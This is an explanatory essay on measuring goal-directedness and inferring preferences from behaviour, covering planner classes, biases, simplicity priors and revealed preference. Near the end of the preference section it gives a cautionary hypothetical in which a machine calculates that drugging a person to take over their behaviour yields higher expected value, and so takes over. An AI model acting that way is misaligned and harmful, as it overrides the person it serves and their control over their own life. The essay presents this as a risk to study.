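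*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) argues that any notion of goal-directedness must consider what a system would have done in other circumstances. Zachary Kenton and colleagues did this earlier by defining an agent as a system that adapts when someone changes how its environment works. But to apply their definition, someone must first label some variables as "mechanisms". The mouse counts as an agent in a model with those labels but not in an otherwise equivalent model without them, whereas its MEG is the same in both. MacDermott and colleagues suggest combining the approaches by computing MEG after deliberate changes to the environment, but leave this to future work.

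The score also depends on how detailed the variables are. Suppose a mouse always takes the largest of four pieces of cheese. If the target variable records only whether the mouse got any cheese, all four choices are equally good and the score is zero. If the variable records the weight of the cheese, the mouse scores 2 bits. MacDermott and colleagues therefore treat MEG as a measure of the evidence for goal-directedness that a set of variables provides, and warn that a low score doesn't show that a system has no goal.

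Computing MEG also requires running various policies in the environment, so a record of past behaviour isn't enough, and the calculation may be intractable in large environments. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* that all methods based on behaviour face a further difficulty, because differences between the world and a system's internal model of it limit what an observer can infer about the system's goals. They conclude that one should examine the system's internals as well.

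MacDermott and colleagues planned to use utility functions that take a neural network's hidden states as input. These might detect goals that no variable outside the network captures. But hidden states can also contain nearly all the information about the action the network is about to take, so a utility function that uses them could reward whatever the network does.

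## How the choice of planner changes the verdict

In CliffWorld, a walker that moved at random a tenth of the time scored far lower for its true goal than one that always made the best move. This is probably because MacDermott and colleagues assume a soft-optimal planner. An epsilon-greedy planner with the right error rate would still save about 1.4 of the 2 bits at each step where only one move is best.

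Every measure so far relies on an assumption of this kind. Ng and Russell assume an exact optimiser, Orseau and colleagues assume an epsilon-greedy planner, and Xu and Rivera draw near-optimal policies. Kosoy compares policies by expected utility alone, without modelling errors, so a mistake lowers a system's score only to the extent that it reduces expected utility. A system therefore has a score only relative to a class of planners.

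### Five planners and their mistakes

| Planner | Prediction | Free parameters | Costs few bits | Costs many bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact optimiser | Always a best action | None | Best actions only | Any mistake |
| Epsilon-greedy | A best action, except for a fixed share of errors | ε | Any mistake, if ε is large | Any mistake, if ε is small |
| Soft-optimal | Better actions exponentially more often | β | Mistakes between near-equals | Mistakes that lose a lot |
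| Depth-limited | The best action, counting only the next h steps | h | Missing a distant reward | Heading for a distant reward |
| Present-biased | The best action after shrinking delayed rewards | k, and a type | Taking a smaller reward that is close | Resisting one |

The last two usually need ε or β as well, since otherwise a single unexplained move would rule them out.

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) models present bias with hyperbolic discounting, which multiplies the value of a reward d steps away by 1/(1 + kd). If k is 1 and each step is a day, $100 today is worth more than $110 tomorrow, which is discounted to $55. But $110 in 31 days is worth more than $100 in 30 days ($3.44 versus $3.23), so the agent's preference reverses as the rewards get closer.

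The planner's type determines whether it foresees this reversal. Suppose the shortest way to a vegetarian café passes a doughnut shop. A naive planner assumes it will weigh the options later as it does now, so it takes the short way and ends up in the doughnut shop. A sophisticated planner predicts that it would give in to the doughnuts, so it takes the longer way.

A biased planner can make good moves take more bits to encode. Suppose a depth-limited planner looks five steps ahead on an open grid, and the only reward is seven steps away. Until the reward is within five steps, the planner assigns equal probability to the four moves. If the walker heads straight for the reward, each of its first two moves therefore takes 2 bits to encode, even though both look purposeful.

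There are many more planners of this sort. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) produce eight, each by changing one part of the standard calculation of an action's value. Changing the transition probabilities gives planners that model people who are optimistic or who overrate their control over events. Changing the rewards gives planners that model people who mind losses more than they enjoy gains. Each planner has one parameter for the strength of its bias.

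### One hundred choices

Suppose an agent makes 100 choices between two options. In 50 of them the better option is worth 4 more than the other, and in the remaining 50 it is worth 0.5 more. The agent picks the worse option 20 times. A uniform code needs one bit per choice, or 100 bits.

An exact optimiser gives these choices a probability of zero, so it can't encode them without a list of exceptions. An epsilon-greedy planner with ε = 0.2 needs 0.32 bits for each of the 80 correct choices and 2.32 bits for each of the 20 errors. The total is about 72 bits, regardless of where the errors occur.

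A soft-optimal planner picks the better option with probability 1/(1 + exp(−β × gap)), so the position of the errors matters:

| Where the 20 errors fall | Epsilon-greedy | Soft-optimal | Best β |
|---|---|---|---|
| All on the small gaps | 72 | 49 | 1.25 |
| Ten on each | 72 | 82 | 0.40 |
| All on the large gaps | 72 | 96 | 0.17 |

In the first row, β = 1.25 makes the better option 99.3 per cent likely when the gap is large and 65 per cent likely when it is small. It therefore takes less than half a bit to encode all 50 large-gap choices, and nearly all of the 49 bits encode the small-gap choices.

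In the last row, an error on a large gap would take 7.2 bits to encode at the same β, and the whole record would take about 176 bits. So β has to fall to about 0.17. At that setting, the planner assigns the better option a probability of only 52 per cent on small gaps, so encoding the agent's 50 small-gap choices takes 47 bits even though all of them were right.

The ranking of the planners reverses between the first row and the last, and the choice of planner also changes how the agents compare. An epsilon-greedy planner saves 28 bits over the uniform code both for the agent that errs on small gaps and for the agent that errs on large gaps. A soft-optimal planner saves 51 bits for the first agent and only 4 for the second. The second agent then looks nearly aimless, although it got 80 of 100 choices right, and pure guessing would do that well less than once in a billion tries.

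Expected utility explains the difference. Always picking the better option gains 225 points over always picking the worse one, and guessing gains 112.5 on average. The first agent gains 215 and the second 145. The soft-optimal verdict is fair as a measure of how reliably an agent gets what the utility function rewards, but less convincing as a test of whether the agent has this goal, because the second agent's errors are too orderly to be noise. That agent may have a bias, or the utility function may differ slightly from what the agent wants.

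The planner doesn't have to be fixed in advance, because choosing one from a short list adds only a few bits to the code. One extra bit specifies which of the two planners is used, and the codes then take about 50 bits for the first agent and 73 for the second. Specifying one of Chan and colleagues' eight planners takes 3 bits.

### When a bias parameter pays for itself

The second agent goes wrong only when a lot is at stake. An epsilon-greedy planner could use this by having one error rate for large gaps and another for small ones. These figures use Orseau and colleagues' code, so they include the cost of not knowing the error rates:

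| Errors on large and small gaps | One error rate | Two error rates |
|---|---|---|
| 10 and 10 | 75.5 | 77.9 |
| 14 and 6 | 75.5 | 75.0 |
| 20 and 0 | 75.5 | 56.8 |

The second rate adds 2.4 bits if the errors are evenly divided, breaks even if they split about 14 to 6, and saves nearly 19 bits if they split 20 to 0.

This assumes that the utility function already determines which choices have large gaps and which have small ones, so specifying the division takes no extra bits. If the observer had instead searched through 1,000 ways of dividing the choices, naming the right one would take 10 bits, and the saving at 20 and 0 would fall to about 9 bits. Naming one of all 2¹⁰⁰ possible divisions takes 100 bits, so it never shortens the overall description.

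Two error rates describe where the agent goes wrong, but present bias might explain why. Suppose the large-gap choices are between a reward worth 6 today and one worth 10 tomorrow, while the small-gap choices are between 6 and 6.5, both today. A present-biased planner with k = 2/3 values tomorrow's 10 at 10/(1 + 2/3) = 6 now, so it predicts an even split on the large-gap choices, and encoding them takes 50 bits. We can then set β to 10, which makes the better option 99.3 per cent likely on the small-gap choices, and encoding all of those takes half a bit.

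The total is 50.5 bits, compared with 96 for the soft-optimal planner without the bias. Even if stating k takes ten bits, the saving over the uniform code rises from 4 bits to about 40.

### What a richer class hides

A better fit can leave the goal less certain. In the last example, suppose a rival hypothesis holds that the agent has no present bias, but assigns a value of 6, not 10, to the thing on offer tomorrow. This hypothesis also predicts an even split and takes 50.5 bits, so we cannot tell from the 100 choices whether the agent is impatient or has a different goal.

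Other choices could distinguish the hypotheses. If the agent must decide now between a reward of 6 in thirty days and one of 10 in thirty-one, the present-biased planner with these settings picks the later reward about 85 per cent of the time, while under the rival hypothesis the split is still even. Each such choice favours the right hypothesis by about 0.4 bits on average. *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) applies this idea to people, choosing environments in which their behaviour reveals the limits on their planning.

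Orseau and colleagues' planner has a similar problem when there are only two options, because it cannot distinguish a goal U from its reverse, −U. They allow the error rate ε to take any value from 0 to 1, and an agent that makes 20 errors in 100 choices when pursuing U makes 80 when pursuing −U. Both goals give the same result, 75.5 bits. Capping ε at one half would remove the reversed goal, but it would also assume that the agent is better than chance at getting what it wants.

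So a richer class of planners fits more behaviour and takes more bits to index, and we learn less about the goal from it. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) models a person with a separate rationality parameter for each feature of a task. It also fits different values to the person's first demonstrations and to later, targeted ones, while keeping one reward function for both. A task with ten features then needs 20 parameters instead of one. The extra parameters may well be justified when there is plenty of data, since attention does vary, but at about 3 bits each, the 20 would use about 60 of the 100 bits in our example.

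The planner at the far end ignores the utility function and returns a stored policy, so it fits any behaviour and is compatible with every goal. Armstrong and Mindermann use this planner to prove that behaviour cannot identify a goal if the choice of planner is unrestricted.

### Inferring biases together with goals

Evans and colleagues take a middle course and allow a few named biases. They describe an agent by its utilities, beliefs, noise level, discount rate k and type. They give every value within a set range equal prior probability, then use Bayes' rule to infer all five together from routes on a small map with restaurants.

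In one case the agent visits a doughnut shop twice and a vegetarian café once. If we assume a planner without present bias, we infer that the agent prefers doughnuts and that the café visit was noise. Under the full model, the probability that it prefers the café is 59 per cent, because on that visit the agent took a long detour that kept it away from a doughnut shop.

Fifty people judged the same three routes, and 54 per cent thought the agent preferred the café. Evans and colleagues treat this as agreement with the model, but the margin of error was 7 points, so an even split is also possible.

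Evans and colleagues' other experiments are more persuasive. In one, 120 people saw the agent go to the café twice and then rated explanations for a new route. They gave the highest ratings to explanations in which the agent gave in to temptation or avoided it. In another, 71 people without this background wrote their own explanations. The model and the people agreed on the top three, and both ranked false beliefs and ordinary preferences above temptation. These experiments test whether the model reasons as people do, not whether people are right, and Evans and colleagues say that the field needs another standard.

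In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019), Shah, Gundotra and colleagues asked whether a program could learn the planner from data without being given a list of biases. Their example is a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline. An observer who assumes hyperbolic discounting might conclude that the student enjoys long nights of writing.

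The experiments used twelve simulated demonstrators on 14-by-14 grids with walls and seven rewarded squares. One demonstrator was optimal, five were biased (naive present bias, sophisticated present bias, short-sightedness, overconfidence and underconfidence), and the other six were noisy versions of these. A neural network served as the planner. Each inferred reward was scored by the share of the maximum true reward that an optimal planner would earn by pursuing it.

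On average across the demonstrators, a network trained to imitate an optimal planner reached 67 per cent, and one trained to imitate a soft-optimal planner reached 80. A network that started close to optimal and then adjusted to the demonstrator reached 86, and one that first saw 7,000 demonstrations with known rewards reached 89.5. Learning the bias therefore helped, but only under the added assumption that the demonstrator was fairly competent or that some rewards were known.

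Without such an assumption the method failed in an instructive way. Shah and colleagues also measured how well each planner and reward predicted the demonstrator's moves after the walls had changed. For the optimal demonstrator, the results were:

| Method | Moves predicted | Reward earned |
|---|---|---|
| Network learned from scratch | 72% | 2.6% |
| Network started close to optimal | 64% | 88.5% |
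| Exact calculation, nearly optimal planner | 26% | 98% |

The method that predicted best inferred a nearly worthless reward. The exact calculation inferred an almost perfect reward, but it predicted little better than guessing among the five available moves, partly because several moves are often equally good. A flexible enough planner can predict behavior well even when the inferred reward is wrong. This is a serious concern for any measure that scores a goal by how well it predicts behavior, because the predictions were tested in new mazes and not only on the original data.

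Shah and colleagues concluded that the benefit of learning biases was much smaller than the loss from replacing an exact planner with a network. Their averages are more favourable to learning than this conclusion suggests. The exact planner averaged only 72 per cent over the twelve demonstrators, because it fell below 9 per cent for two of the noisy ones. The loss was found with networks from 2019 and may not occur with newer ones.

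Chan and colleagues later separated the two problems, again with simulated people, by using exact calculations and giving the observer the correct planner. In small random worlds, seven of the eight biases could, at some strength and with enough data, make a reward easier to infer than perfect rationality did. In a driving simulator with four possible rewards, identifying the right one takes 2 bits. A driver who planned seven steps ahead behaved much the same under all four, and so supplied almost no information. A driver who planned three steps ahead supplied about 1 bit, because it would leave the road to overtake if its preference for speed was strong enough.

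The results were much worse when the observer assumed the wrong planner. An observer who treated a biased person as soft-optimal could end up with a worse guess about what the person wanted than before seeing any behaviour. If a short-sighted person takes a small reward nearby, for example, they seem to this observer to care little about a larger one further away. The observer could often do well by assuming the right kind of bias, even at the wrong strength, which is encouraging if only a short list of planners is available.

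Mathematical results support the same conclusion. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that reward inference tolerates no error about the planner if it assumes an exact optimiser. If it assumes a soft-optimal planner, it tolerates many kinds of error, as long as the inferred reward only has to lead to the right best policy. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* shows that if the reward must also rank all other policies correctly, the only error tolerated is a wrong β. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, add that a very mild error about the planner can produce a very large error in the reward.

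### Fixing the class in advance

A general principle might determine the planners, so that the observer doesn't have to choose them. One candidate is resource-rationality, the idea that people and animals make good use of limited time, memory and attention. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) describes it as including a penalty for the effort of thinking in the utility function. The agent then picks the policy that best balances results and effort.

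The soft-optimal planner is a special case. Suppose that an agent has a default policy, and that each nat by which its choices depart from the default costs 1/β. The best policy then gives each action a probability proportional to

default(a) × exp(βQ(a)).

If the default policy is uniform, this planner is the soft-optimal one. But the principle doesn't fix the default. At β = 0 the agent follows the default, so an observer who may choose any default can again fit any behaviour. The description therefore has to include the bits needed to specify the default.

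*Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse et al., 2025) develops a more specific version. Its simulated driver is penalized for every object it keeps in mind, so it attends to only some of the cars, cones and ice patches on the road and plans as if the others weren't there. Three weights adjust how likely it is to notice each kind of object.

Banerjee and colleagues then tried to explain a driver who tended to ignore ice, using a planner that didn't model attention. They fitted β, ε, the discount factor and a bonus for driving on ice between cones, and kept the known rewards fixed. The fitted planner was still noisier than the driver and sometimes missed the goal. It also favoured the first of two ice patches, while the driver used both about equally. Fitting these four parameters didn't make up for using the wrong kind of planner. Banerjee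 and colleagues picked this scene to show that such failures exist, so it isn't evidence of how common they are.

With the right kind of planner, 125 drives per simulated driver were enough to recover the weights for ice and cones well. The weight for parked cars was harder to recover, because hitting a parked car carries such a large penalty that the driver usually noticed parked cars whatever its bias. The method has not yet been tested on human drivers, or used to infer the rewards at the same time as the weights.

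Armstrong and Mindermann doubt that resource-rationality can determine the planner for people. Under this approach, many biases might count as good uses of limited thought in the environments where humans evolved, but they think working this out in practice would be extremely difficult. The approach would also assume that human goals are roughly evolution's goals, an assumption they reject.

A penalty for computing time is simpler. Suppose a planner tries every sequence of h moves on a grid with four possible moves at each step. It examines 4ʰ sequences, which adds 2h bits if the penalty is logarithmic, as in Kosoy's measure. Looking ten steps ahead instead of five must then shorten the description of the behaviour by at least 10 bits to be worthwhile. But the penalty depends on the search method. Working backwards from the goal on a small grid is far quicker than trying every sequence, so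 looking further ahead adds very little to the penalty.

Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, estimate the computing time from behaviour. Their planner improves its answer step by step until its budget runs out, and they infer the budget together with the goal. It predicted routes, the meaning of people's utterances, and moves in human chess games at least as well as a soft-optimal planner. The inferred budgets also correlated with players' skill, which suggests that the parameter reflects something about the players and doesn't just help fit the data.

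However, a limit on computing time does not exclude the planner that ignores its utility function, because looking up a stored policy is very fast.

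## Why simplicity does not single out one goal

Armstrong and Mindermann ask whether a machine could learn what people want by watching them, and their argument centres on a planner that ignores its reward function. They assume the machine already has the person's whole policy π and an accurate model of the environment, so further observation would add nothing. The machine only has to split π into a planner p and a reward function R such that p(R) = π.

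### Every reward fits every policy

For any policy π and any reward function R, a planner that returns π whatever reward function it is given will turn R into π. So if nothing restricts the planner, knowing everything a person would ever do doesn't rule out any reward function.

Watching an optimal agent in many environments can remove much of the classical ambiguity in rewards. It doesn't help here, because the planner can also store what the person does in each new environment. Bayes' rule doesn't help either. The probability of the policy given a reward is

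P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) P(p),

where the sum runs over planners, and it has no value until someone supplies P(p), the prior probability of each planner. Armstrong and Mindermann see this as an instance of David Hume's point that one can't derive an "ought" from an "is" without extra assumptions.

They measure the harm from this ignorance by regret, the gap between what the best policy for a reward would earn and what the chosen policy earns. Their bound comes from *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), which deals with agents whose reward signal may be wrong. Suppose a policy earns G under R, where the best policy earns M and the worst earns m. Its regret is M − G. Under −R, the worst policy becomes the best and earns −m, while the chosen policy earns −G, so its regret is G − m. The two regrets add up to M − m, so at least one of them is at least half of that. If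 R is the reward with the largest gap between M and m, that gap is the largest possible regret, so every policy has at least half the largest possible regret under either R or −R.

*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives an example with two states, in which the system doesn't know which one carries a reward. If it alternates between them, it loses half of the attainable reward whichever state has the reward, and no policy has a better worst case. Settling in one state risks losing all of it. A machine that guesses a person's goal and then pursues it single-mindedly is closer to this second case.

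The bound covers only the worst case and assumes that every reward is still possible. People often guess correctly under similar conditions, for instance by fitting a simple curve to data, so one might hope that a preference for short descriptions would also pick out the right planner and reward.

### Three degenerate decompositions

Armstrong and Mindermann's main claim is that it doesn't. They construct three pairs that reproduce any given policy π:

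- a planner that always returns π, with a reward of zero everywhere
- a greedy planner, which takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with the contrived reward R_π
- an anti-greedy planner, which takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with −R_π

None of these pairs explains anything, because each just contains a copy of π in its planner or reward. But each is only slightly longer than π itself.

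In the maze of 100 by 100 cells, a 500-bit planner and a 13-bit goal generate the walker's whole policy. Suppose the description lengths are 10 bits for "ignore the reward", 2 for the zero reward, 15 for the greedy planner, 10 for the rule that turns a policy into R_π, and 2 for each change of sign. These figures are invented, but all these operations are short to write in an ordinary programming language.

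| Planner | Reward | Planner bits | Reward bits | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | Reach the goal cell | 500 | 13 | 513 |
| Ideal, sign reversed | Avoid the goal cell | 502 | 15 | 517 |
| Always returns π | Zero | 523 | 2 | 525 |
| Greedy | R_π | 15 | 523 | 538 |
| Anti-greedy | −R_π | 17 | 525 | 542 |

The general proof works the same way. It starts with the shortest pair that produces π, runs that pair to get π, and wraps the result in one of the degenerate forms. If the wrapping adds at most c bits, the degenerate pair is within c bits of the minimum. Armstrong and Mindermann call a language "c-reasonable" if it can carry out each of these conversions, and the change of signs, with at most c extra bits. The definition excludes the language that encodes one favoured pair as "0", but someone still has to decide how large c may be.

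Even a small c matters. In the table, the planner that always returns π is 12 bits longer than the ideal planner paired with its goal, so a prior that halves with each extra bit favours the ideal planner by 4,096 to 1. This degenerate pair is longer because it contains the ideal planner and the goal. The theorem therefore shows that degenerate pairs are always near the minimum, but not that they are shorter than the pair we want.

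On an open grid of the same size, the walker's policy also follows from the 63-bit rule of closing the row gap and then the column gap. A planner that always returns this policy, paired with a reward of zero, takes 75 bits to describe, while the ideal planner and its goal still take 513. The prior therefore overwhelmingly favours the view that the walker has no goal.

### Must the reasonable decomposition be longer?

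Armstrong and Mindermann think people are more like the walker on the open grid than the walker in the maze. They call a decomposition "reasonable" if it agrees with human judgements about rationality, and they argue that a reasonable decomposition of a human policy is much longer than the shortest one. They label this claim a conjecture and the theorem that depends on it informal.

The argument starts from the complexity of human biases. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable decomposition would have to include the exact size of such effects in every situation. However, any full description of the policy must already include what people pay after seeing each number, so the decomposition adds only what they would have paid without the bias.

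*Preferences and biases, the information argument* makes this point more simply by arguing that biases and preferences together contain more information than behaviour does. Armstrong (2021), in *Toy model of preference, bias, and extra information*, illustrates it with a person bidding for chocolate in an auction where the best strategy is to bid what the chocolate is worth to them. The person prefers either milk chocolate, described as "sweet", or dark chocolate, described as "sour". They may also have a bias that makes the descriptions reverse their bids. These four combinations of preference and bias produce only two patterns of bidding, so the bids leave one bit undetermined.

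But more information needn't mean a longer description. The maze walker's table of arrows takes 20,000 bits and doesn't mention a goal, while the 513-bit program contains the goal and also generates the table. In general, up to a constant,

K(p, R) = K(π) + K(p, R | the shortest program for π).

The last term is only a few bits if the shortest program for π works by running p on R, but it may be large otherwise. The information argument therefore assumes what the conjecture was supposed to establish. A critic of the paper made much the same objection, and pointed out that the intended pair could be extremely complex and still be the simplest way to generate a human policy.

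One reviewer of Armstrong and Mindermann's submitted version also thought this step lacked support. The formal proof in that version assumed that the facts about bias add more than five times a certain constant, which might itself be large, to the length of the policy. Armstrong and Mindermann's explanation later persuaded the reviewer to raise the paper's score. The published version has the conjecture instead.

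Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that any particular decomposition involves many arbitrary choices. Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour in systematically different ways. People disagree about the rational answer to the Allais paradox, and some change their minds when they hear an argument. Even the order of questions affects what people say about their values.

Suppose that settling all these choices takes k bits. Each reasonable pair is then k bits longer, but there are 2ᵏ of them, and

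2ᵏ × 2^(−(L + k)) = 2^(−L),

where L is the length without those choices. Together the reasonable pairs have as much prior probability as a single pair of length L. The arbitrariness leaves the observer unsure which reasonable pair to choose, but it gives no reason to prefer a degenerate one.

Their remaining evidence is that people have studied human rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple method for inferring preferences from behaviour. This seems weak, because a method can be short to describe but impossible to carry out. One example is "Try every program of this length until one outputs the policy", which would find the maze walker's goal. People may have failed to find a decomposition only because the search is hard.

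It therefore matters whether the shortest program for human behaviour contains anything like a planner and a reward. One commenter on the critic's article would be astonished if people had a reward in their heads that they were trying to maximise. The critic also suspects that the simplest program would have many components, and that people would not agree on which of them count as goals. This is a better argument for the conjecture than the three in the paper, but it is a guess about psychology rather than a result about description length.

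### Opposite goals of nearly equal length

The sign-reversal argument doesn't depend on the conjecture. If a planner p and reward R reproduce a policy π, their negatives do too. Let (−p)(R) = p(−R), so that (−p)(−R) = p(R) = π. Negating both in a program may only require replacing "max" with "min" and 1 with −1. So even if the reasonable pair is the shortest of all, a pair with exactly the opposite goal is at most c bits longer.

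In a given language, "max" can have a description a few bits shorter than "min", but not every pair can have a shorter description than its negative. Reversing the signs twice restores the original pair, so if the first reversal lengthens the description, the second shortens it by the same number of bits.

The reversed pair can be rejected by assuming that nobody tries to get as little as possible of what they want. This assumption is sensible, but it goes beyond simplicity and doesn't remove all opposite goals. Armstrong and Mindermann describe Alice, who is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house that loses only if Bob has the other two tens. The cards alone make that unlikely, but Bob has been betting very confidently. Alice calls. She may want money and have judged Bob's hand by the odds, or she may want to seduce him by letting him win and have judged his hand by his manner.

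In this hand the two rewards are exact opposites, but Alice is rational under either explanation. The explanations also differ in how she forms her beliefs. Armstrong and Mindermann write a short program for each version. Reading Alice's program would show which version describes her, provided that variables with names like "probability of winning" represent what their names suggest. Watching her play a hand where she knew Bob's cards would also help, but only if we assume something about how people act on what they know.

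The critic objected that the same argument would count against using simplicity in physics. One could describe the universe as an empty starting state plus the law "and then all these events happen", which is as degenerate as a planner that always returns π. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* suggests a reply. If two theories of gravity make identical predictions forever, it makes no practical difference which one we use. The choice does matter for theories of preferences, because two machines can predict the same behaviour from the maze walker, yet one will try to help it reach the goal cell and the other will try to keep it away. The critic's answer is that physicists also use laws to work out what would have happened in other circumstances, and the degenerate law would get this wrong. That seems right, but it means that the case for simplicity in physics also depends on more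 than predictions.

### Counting computing time

Earlier, counting computing time helped to separate goals from other descriptions, so one might expect it to help here. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann consider the measure

Kt(p, R) = length of p + length of R + log(running time),

and a stricter one that adds the running time itself. Neither excludes the planner that always returns π, since it never looks at its reward and takes no longer than π does.

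The greedy planner with R_π seems more vulnerable, because it has to run π once for each available action to find the best one. With four moves, this adds only 2 bits when the measure takes the logarithm of running time, but it may add far more under the stricter measure. Armstrong and Mindermann avoid the extra runs by letting the planner read the reward's source code. If the code has the form "1 if π would do this, otherwise 0", the planner extracts π and runs it once.

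Some people have proposed requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex. This excludes all three standard pairs, but a pair that encodes half the policy in each part still meets the requirement. For a hundred random arrows on the ten-by-ten grid, the planner could store the arrows for the left half and follow a contrived reward on the right half, with the planner and the reward each taking about 100 bits.

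### Which goal, and how goal-directed

These results concern which goal a system has, but a measure can quantify how goal-directed the system is without identifying that goal. MacDermott and colleagues define goal-directedness relative to a stated utility function, and their score is the same for a goal and its negative. In the maze, the goal cell saves 19,487 bits compared with the table of arrows, and the reversed pair saves 19,483, even though its goal is the opposite.

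The degenerate pairs can still distort a measure of goal-directedness if the only rival is a table. The walker that always goes up then looks strongly goal-directed, as before, and even a reward of zero is enough if the planner may store "go up". Comparing each pair with the policy's own shortest description prevents this, because a degenerate pair contains a description of the policy and so can't be much shorter. (By the earlier bound, no other pair can either, unless the measure also changes the comparison or counts computing time on one side only.)

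Kosoy's measure instead uses the complexity of the simplest policy that does at least as well as the agent. If the reward is always zero, the simplest policy does as well as any other, so the score is at most zero. The maze walker's reversed goal, avoiding the goal cell, also scores at most zero, because the walker does as badly as possible at it and every policy does at least as well.

Fixing the planner also makes simplicity useful again. Suppose the observer knows that the maze walker uses the ideal planner, so describing the planner takes no bits. The zero reward no longer predicts anything. R_π still fits, but it takes 523 bits, which is 510 more than the 13 for the goal cell. *Adaptation Executors and the Telos Margin* describes this asymmetry for agents that truly optimise their utility function. The shortest such function can be longer than the description of the behaviour by at most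 a constant, but there is no limit on how much shorter it can be.

Even then, the observer may not find a unique goal. Shaping the rewards, or assigning utilities to situations that never arise, can leave the policy unchanged while adding few bits to the description. Alice's case also remains ambiguous if the observer doesn't know how she forms beliefs. A very high score can therefore be good evidence that a system is pursuing some goal, but weak evidence about what it would do, or want done, in a new situation.

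Kosoy conjectured, contrary to Armstrong's claim, that a high enough score would at least determine which policies serve the goal, though she later doubted her formal statement of the conjecture. Her approach excludes the degenerate pairs by assuming that a system is good at achieving its goal, but no amount of behaviour can confirm this assumption about planners.

### Normative assumptions

Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions of this kind "normative", because they specify what counts as a likely goal or as roughly rational behaviour. They don't conclude that inferring preferences is hopeless. People often agree about what somebody else wants and where that person is being irrational, so they must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity. The practical task is to find a small set of these assumptions that lets a machine infer the rest from data. They mention one promising start,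 which is to learn a planner that begins close to noisy rationality, as Shah and colleagues tested.

A commenter suggested that the missing evidence is already available, because people say things like "if I were more rational, I'd be exercising now". Such statements can't exclude a degenerate pair by themselves, because the person's policy includes everything they say, and a planner that always returns the policy also reproduces those words. Armstrong replied that using such statements as evidence about preferences requires an assumption about when people are telling the truth. That assumption may be quite modest, since most of the statements can be informative even if some are false.

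*Preferences and biases, the information argument* suggests that a machine that already understood human concepts might need only a pointer to a collection of psychology research and the instruction to treat it as roughly true. When asked, its author said this would not lead to the right assumptions, but expected it to get much closer than other approaches.

It is less clear what would make the assumptions right. *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* extends Dennett's intentional stance to systems that have preferences but may pursue them irrationally. If attributing preferences is a stance, there may be no hidden fact about which decomposition is true, though a machine that acts on someone's behalf still has to choose one. On this view, the failure of simplicity would be less surprising, since nothing guarantees that the shortest description is the one people find reasonable.

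Making the wrong goals improbable may not be enough for such a machine. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine one that can leave a person alone or take over their behaviour, for instance with drugs. Suppose that leaving the person alone is worth 10 points. The machine could instead make them crave something very easy to supply. Satisfying that craving is worth only 5 points under the person's ordinary goal, but 1,000 points if the craving is what they really want in that condition. The machine gives the second possibility a probability of 1 per cent. The expected value of taking over is then 0.01 × 1,000 + 0.99 × 5, or about 15 points, which is more than 10, so the machine takes over.

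## Tests of utility maximisation on human choices

Economists avoid degenerate planners by fixing the planner in advance. They assume a shopper buys the best basket of goods the budget allows, and ask whether any utility function fits the purchases. They let utility depend only on what is in the basket, so some sets of purchases fit no utility function. *A Frequentist Approach to Revealed Preference Analysis* (2022) traces this approach, called revealed preference, to work by Paul Samuelson in 1938.

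### Baskets, budgets and cycles

Suppose a shopper has €12 to spend on apples and bananas on Monday, and another €12 on Tuesday. Apples cost €4 a kilo on Monday and €3 on Tuesday, while bananas cost €3 on Monday and €4 on Tuesday. Here are three ways of spending the money:

| Monday's basket | Tuesday's basket | Tuesday's basket at Monday's prices | Monday's basket at Tuesday's prices | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
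| 4 kg bananas | 4 kg apples | €16 | €16 | passes |
| 3 kg apples | 4 kg apples | €16 | €9 | passes |
| 3 kg apples | 3 kg bananas | €9 | €9 | fails |

The third shopper could have bought the bananas on Monday with €3 left over for more fruit, so the apples must have been worth more to them. On Tuesday they could have bought the apples with €3 left over, so the bananas must have been worth more. No utility function over baskets satisfies both conditions. The first shopper may want as many kilos of fruit as possible, and the second may care mostly about apples.

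Basket A is "directly revealed preferred" to basket B if the shopper bought A when B cost no more. A chain of these comparisons can link baskets the shopper never compared directly. The Generalised Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP) forbids cycles in which a chain leads from A to B but the shopper bought B when A was strictly cheaper.

Sydney Afriat's 1967 theorem, as Crawford and Tian (2026) state it in *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions*, is that a finite set of purchases fits a well-behaved utility function if and only if it satisfies GARP. A well-behaved function is continuous, increases with more goods, and is concave (roughly, extra helpings add less and less). Crawford and De Rock (2013), in *Empirical Revealed Preference*, point out that concavity adds nothing testable, since purchases that fit a utility function without a point of satiation also fit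 a well-behaved one.

The theorem also reduces the test to a set of inequalities. For every occasion i, one looks for a utility level Uᵢ and a positive number λᵢ, the value of an extra euro, such that for every pair of occasions

Uᵢ ≤ Uⱼ + λⱼ pⱼ·(xᵢ − xⱼ),

where pⱼ is the list of prices on occasion j and xⱼ the basket bought. For the third shopper, Tuesday's basket cost €3 less than Monday's at Monday's prices, and the reverse held on Tuesday. The inequalities are therefore U_Tue ≤ U_Mon − 3λ_Mon and U_Mon ≤ U_Tue − 3λ_Tue. Adding them gives 0 ≤ −3(λ_Mon + λ_Tue), which is impossible.

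If suitable numbers exist, they define a utility function. The utility of any basket x is the smallest value of Uⱼ + λⱼ pⱼ·(x − xⱼ) over all occasions j. This function uses two numbers for each occasion, but when there are two goods and the budget is known, one number is enough to describe each purchase. The function may therefore take more bits to describe than the purchases it explains, so passing the test doesn't show that the shopper has a goal with a short description.

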